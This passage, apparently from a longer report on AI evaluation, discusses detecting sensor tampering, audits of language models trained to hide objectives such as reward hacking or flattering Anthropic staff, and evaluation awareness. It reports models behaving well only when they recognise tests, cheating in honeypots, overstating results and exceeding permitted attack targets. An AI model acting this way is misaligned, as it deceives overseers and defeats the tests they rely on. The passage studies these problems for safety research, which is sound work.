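Here d̂ is the unit vector pointing from the average activations for examples with at least one bad measurement to the average for examples with only good ones. PACE then trains a probe on the trusted set using z′, in the hope that only the outcome remains for it to learn.

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. They also used the true outcomes to decide which methods to feature, so some of the success may reflect that choice. A developer with a real tampering problem could not choose methods this way, because the true outcomes would not be available.

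Looking for failed tampering also requires counterexamples, in this case tampering attempts that fail and leave evidence. In the diamond data, 15% of the untrusted programs had mixed measurements. If every tampering attempt had succeeded completely, no program would have had them. The text and function datasets contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which may be why the methods did worse there. For example, one fake positive in the function dataset is a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and leaves no sign of tampering.

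### Telling mechanisms apart

Methods like these could still work if genuine success and tampering arise from different mechanisms inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether an efficient test can always tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same result.

Its main analogy is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, choose a smaller number a, compute aⁿ and divide by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. With a = 2, the number 7 passes, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2. The number 9 fails, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8. Primes pass for every a, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

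An AI system that searches for a large prime with some rare property, and can recognise primes only by the Fermat test, might return a Carmichael number, which can pass the test without being prime. Similarly, a system that searches for actions predicted to produce pictures of smiling people might choose one that makes people happy, or one that feeds the cameras a fake picture.

Better tests for primes exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test. It uses the fact that, for a prime n, only 1 and n − 1 of the numbers below n have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 561, the number 67 also has this property, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. The test finds 67 when it starts from a = 2, which proves that 561 is not prime. But mathematicians had no test that could do this until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive one automatically from Fermat's.

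ARC estimates a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It knows of no clear counterexample but considers this limited evidence, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. If no efficient way to recognise tampering exists, studying the model's internals would not help. One fallback is to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the task.

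### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

An auditor often has to search for a problem without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in how its training rewarded answers, which is known as reward hacking, and the researchers trained it further to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. In another 2025 experiment, auditors who could only interact with models from the outside could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

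People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They gave it 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was writing programs that work only on the test cases. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on fictional documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

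The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts for each model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
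| Prefilling: the auditor chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a tool that runs automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changes the model's activations to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many different prompts. When the auditing agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chat. Tools that use the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools in the table. Honesty steering often made models report problems they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

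Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average was 51.3% for the easiest type, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest type. Text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest type, probably because continuing a document resembles those models' training. A goal that emerged from ordinary training might have no documents describing it.

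Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but behaved normally with everyone else. This hidden behaviour resembles a shared shortcut, because an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing wrong. An auditing agent rarely found it through chat, and none of the tools based on the models' internals helped. With user sampling, where the models write user messages, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It succeeded because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so nobody had to guess which kind of input was missing. The agent then claimed to work there itself and compared the feedback.

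All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these figures do not show how often the agent would report a problem in a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get the same scores as one that always behaves well. Being tested is then a shortcut that all evaluations share, and the counterexamples are cases of real use, or tests that the model mistakes for real use.

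Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the cases that it takes for real use, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share d of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-d)\,r.$$

With r = 10%, the measured rate is 5% if the model recognises half of the tests and 0.1% if it recognises 99% of them. If it recognises them all, the measured rate is zero, and more tests of the same kind will not change that.

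Evaluation awareness was already affecting tests in 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment, and often their exact purpose. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the result an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

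The same month, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model.

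A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This separation is well short of perfect, and the models may not use the information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

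Anthropic released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card gives these figures for automated audits:

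| Model | Transcripts in which awareness of a test influenced a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be compared with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which was based on what the model said. For the newer figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and another model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

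A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence of the size of the effect. It used a honeypot, a test that gives a model a tempting chance to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Adding the line works like a counterfactual edit to the cue, since the opportunity to cheat was the same.

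The author calls the results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work and one environment, and the 34% was measured in a test, so it is not the rate in real use. But the experiment suggests how a low score could mislead. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. Yet when peralice looked beyond the honeypots, the two models seemed to exploit weak grading and overstate their results about equally often.

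Transformer, an online publication about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mention in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. The independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

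### Where the comparison with shortcuts fails

Developers can break the link between background and label for a bird classifier by collecting new photographs of waterbirds on land. The classifier does not behave differently because it is being tested. A language model might, and a new stress test may not solve this problem because the model may recognise that it is also a test. Varying the task would expose a game-playing model that has learned to go right instead of getting the coin, but it might not expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

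On the other hand, developers already know that being tested could be a cue, whereas they may never have thought of surgical ink. But they may not know which details give a test away. Fortune reported that Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested especially often when a scenario was strange. More realistic scenarios could therefore reduce the problem, although a model that mentions being tested less often might still recognise tests without saying so.

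The effect of this cue is also harder to predict. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might take risks because the consequences seem imaginary, even though it would avoid those risks in real use. In the second case, tests would make the model look worse than it is.

Unlike classifiers, agents can create the conditions in which their learned goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when few remain. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it improved enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own skill had caused the shortage of trees, so a test of its early behaviour would not have included one.

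What counts as a goal is also more open to dispute than what counts as a background. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour performs the corresponding task well, even if nothing inside the model represents that goal. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, as going right and going to the wall did in CoinRun, so a developer who rules out one unintended goal may still have others to consider.

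### Problems that tests do find

Tests can still provide strong evidence of a problem. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result is clear evidence of misbehaviour, whether or not the model recognised the test. Astra's perfect score is harder to interpret, because a model that respects limits only in tests could also achieve it.

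Developers also act on such results. OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

Developers can learn from misbehaviour in tests they designed for another purpose. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

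A model's internals might reveal a problem even if the model passes every behavioural test. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals is unlikely to persuade many people by itself. Suppose a probe predicts that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but nobody can understand how, even after an explanation. According to the essay, a company would probably not take costly action on that basis, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support.

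This argument is about what would convince people, and the probe could still be right. Model internals could still help researchers find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or support one explanation of a suspicious action over another. Employees who trust the method could become more cautious, and a company could commit in advance to act on its results. Redwood Research warns that people searching for bad behaviour may be able to make any model look misaligned if they try hard enough.

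In audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, examining a model's internals helped an agent find behavioural evidence of a bias. One group of models was sceptical of regulation only when it concerned AI. On one of these models, the agent identified the bias in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers showed the bias. Other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes, including two tools that did not use its internals.
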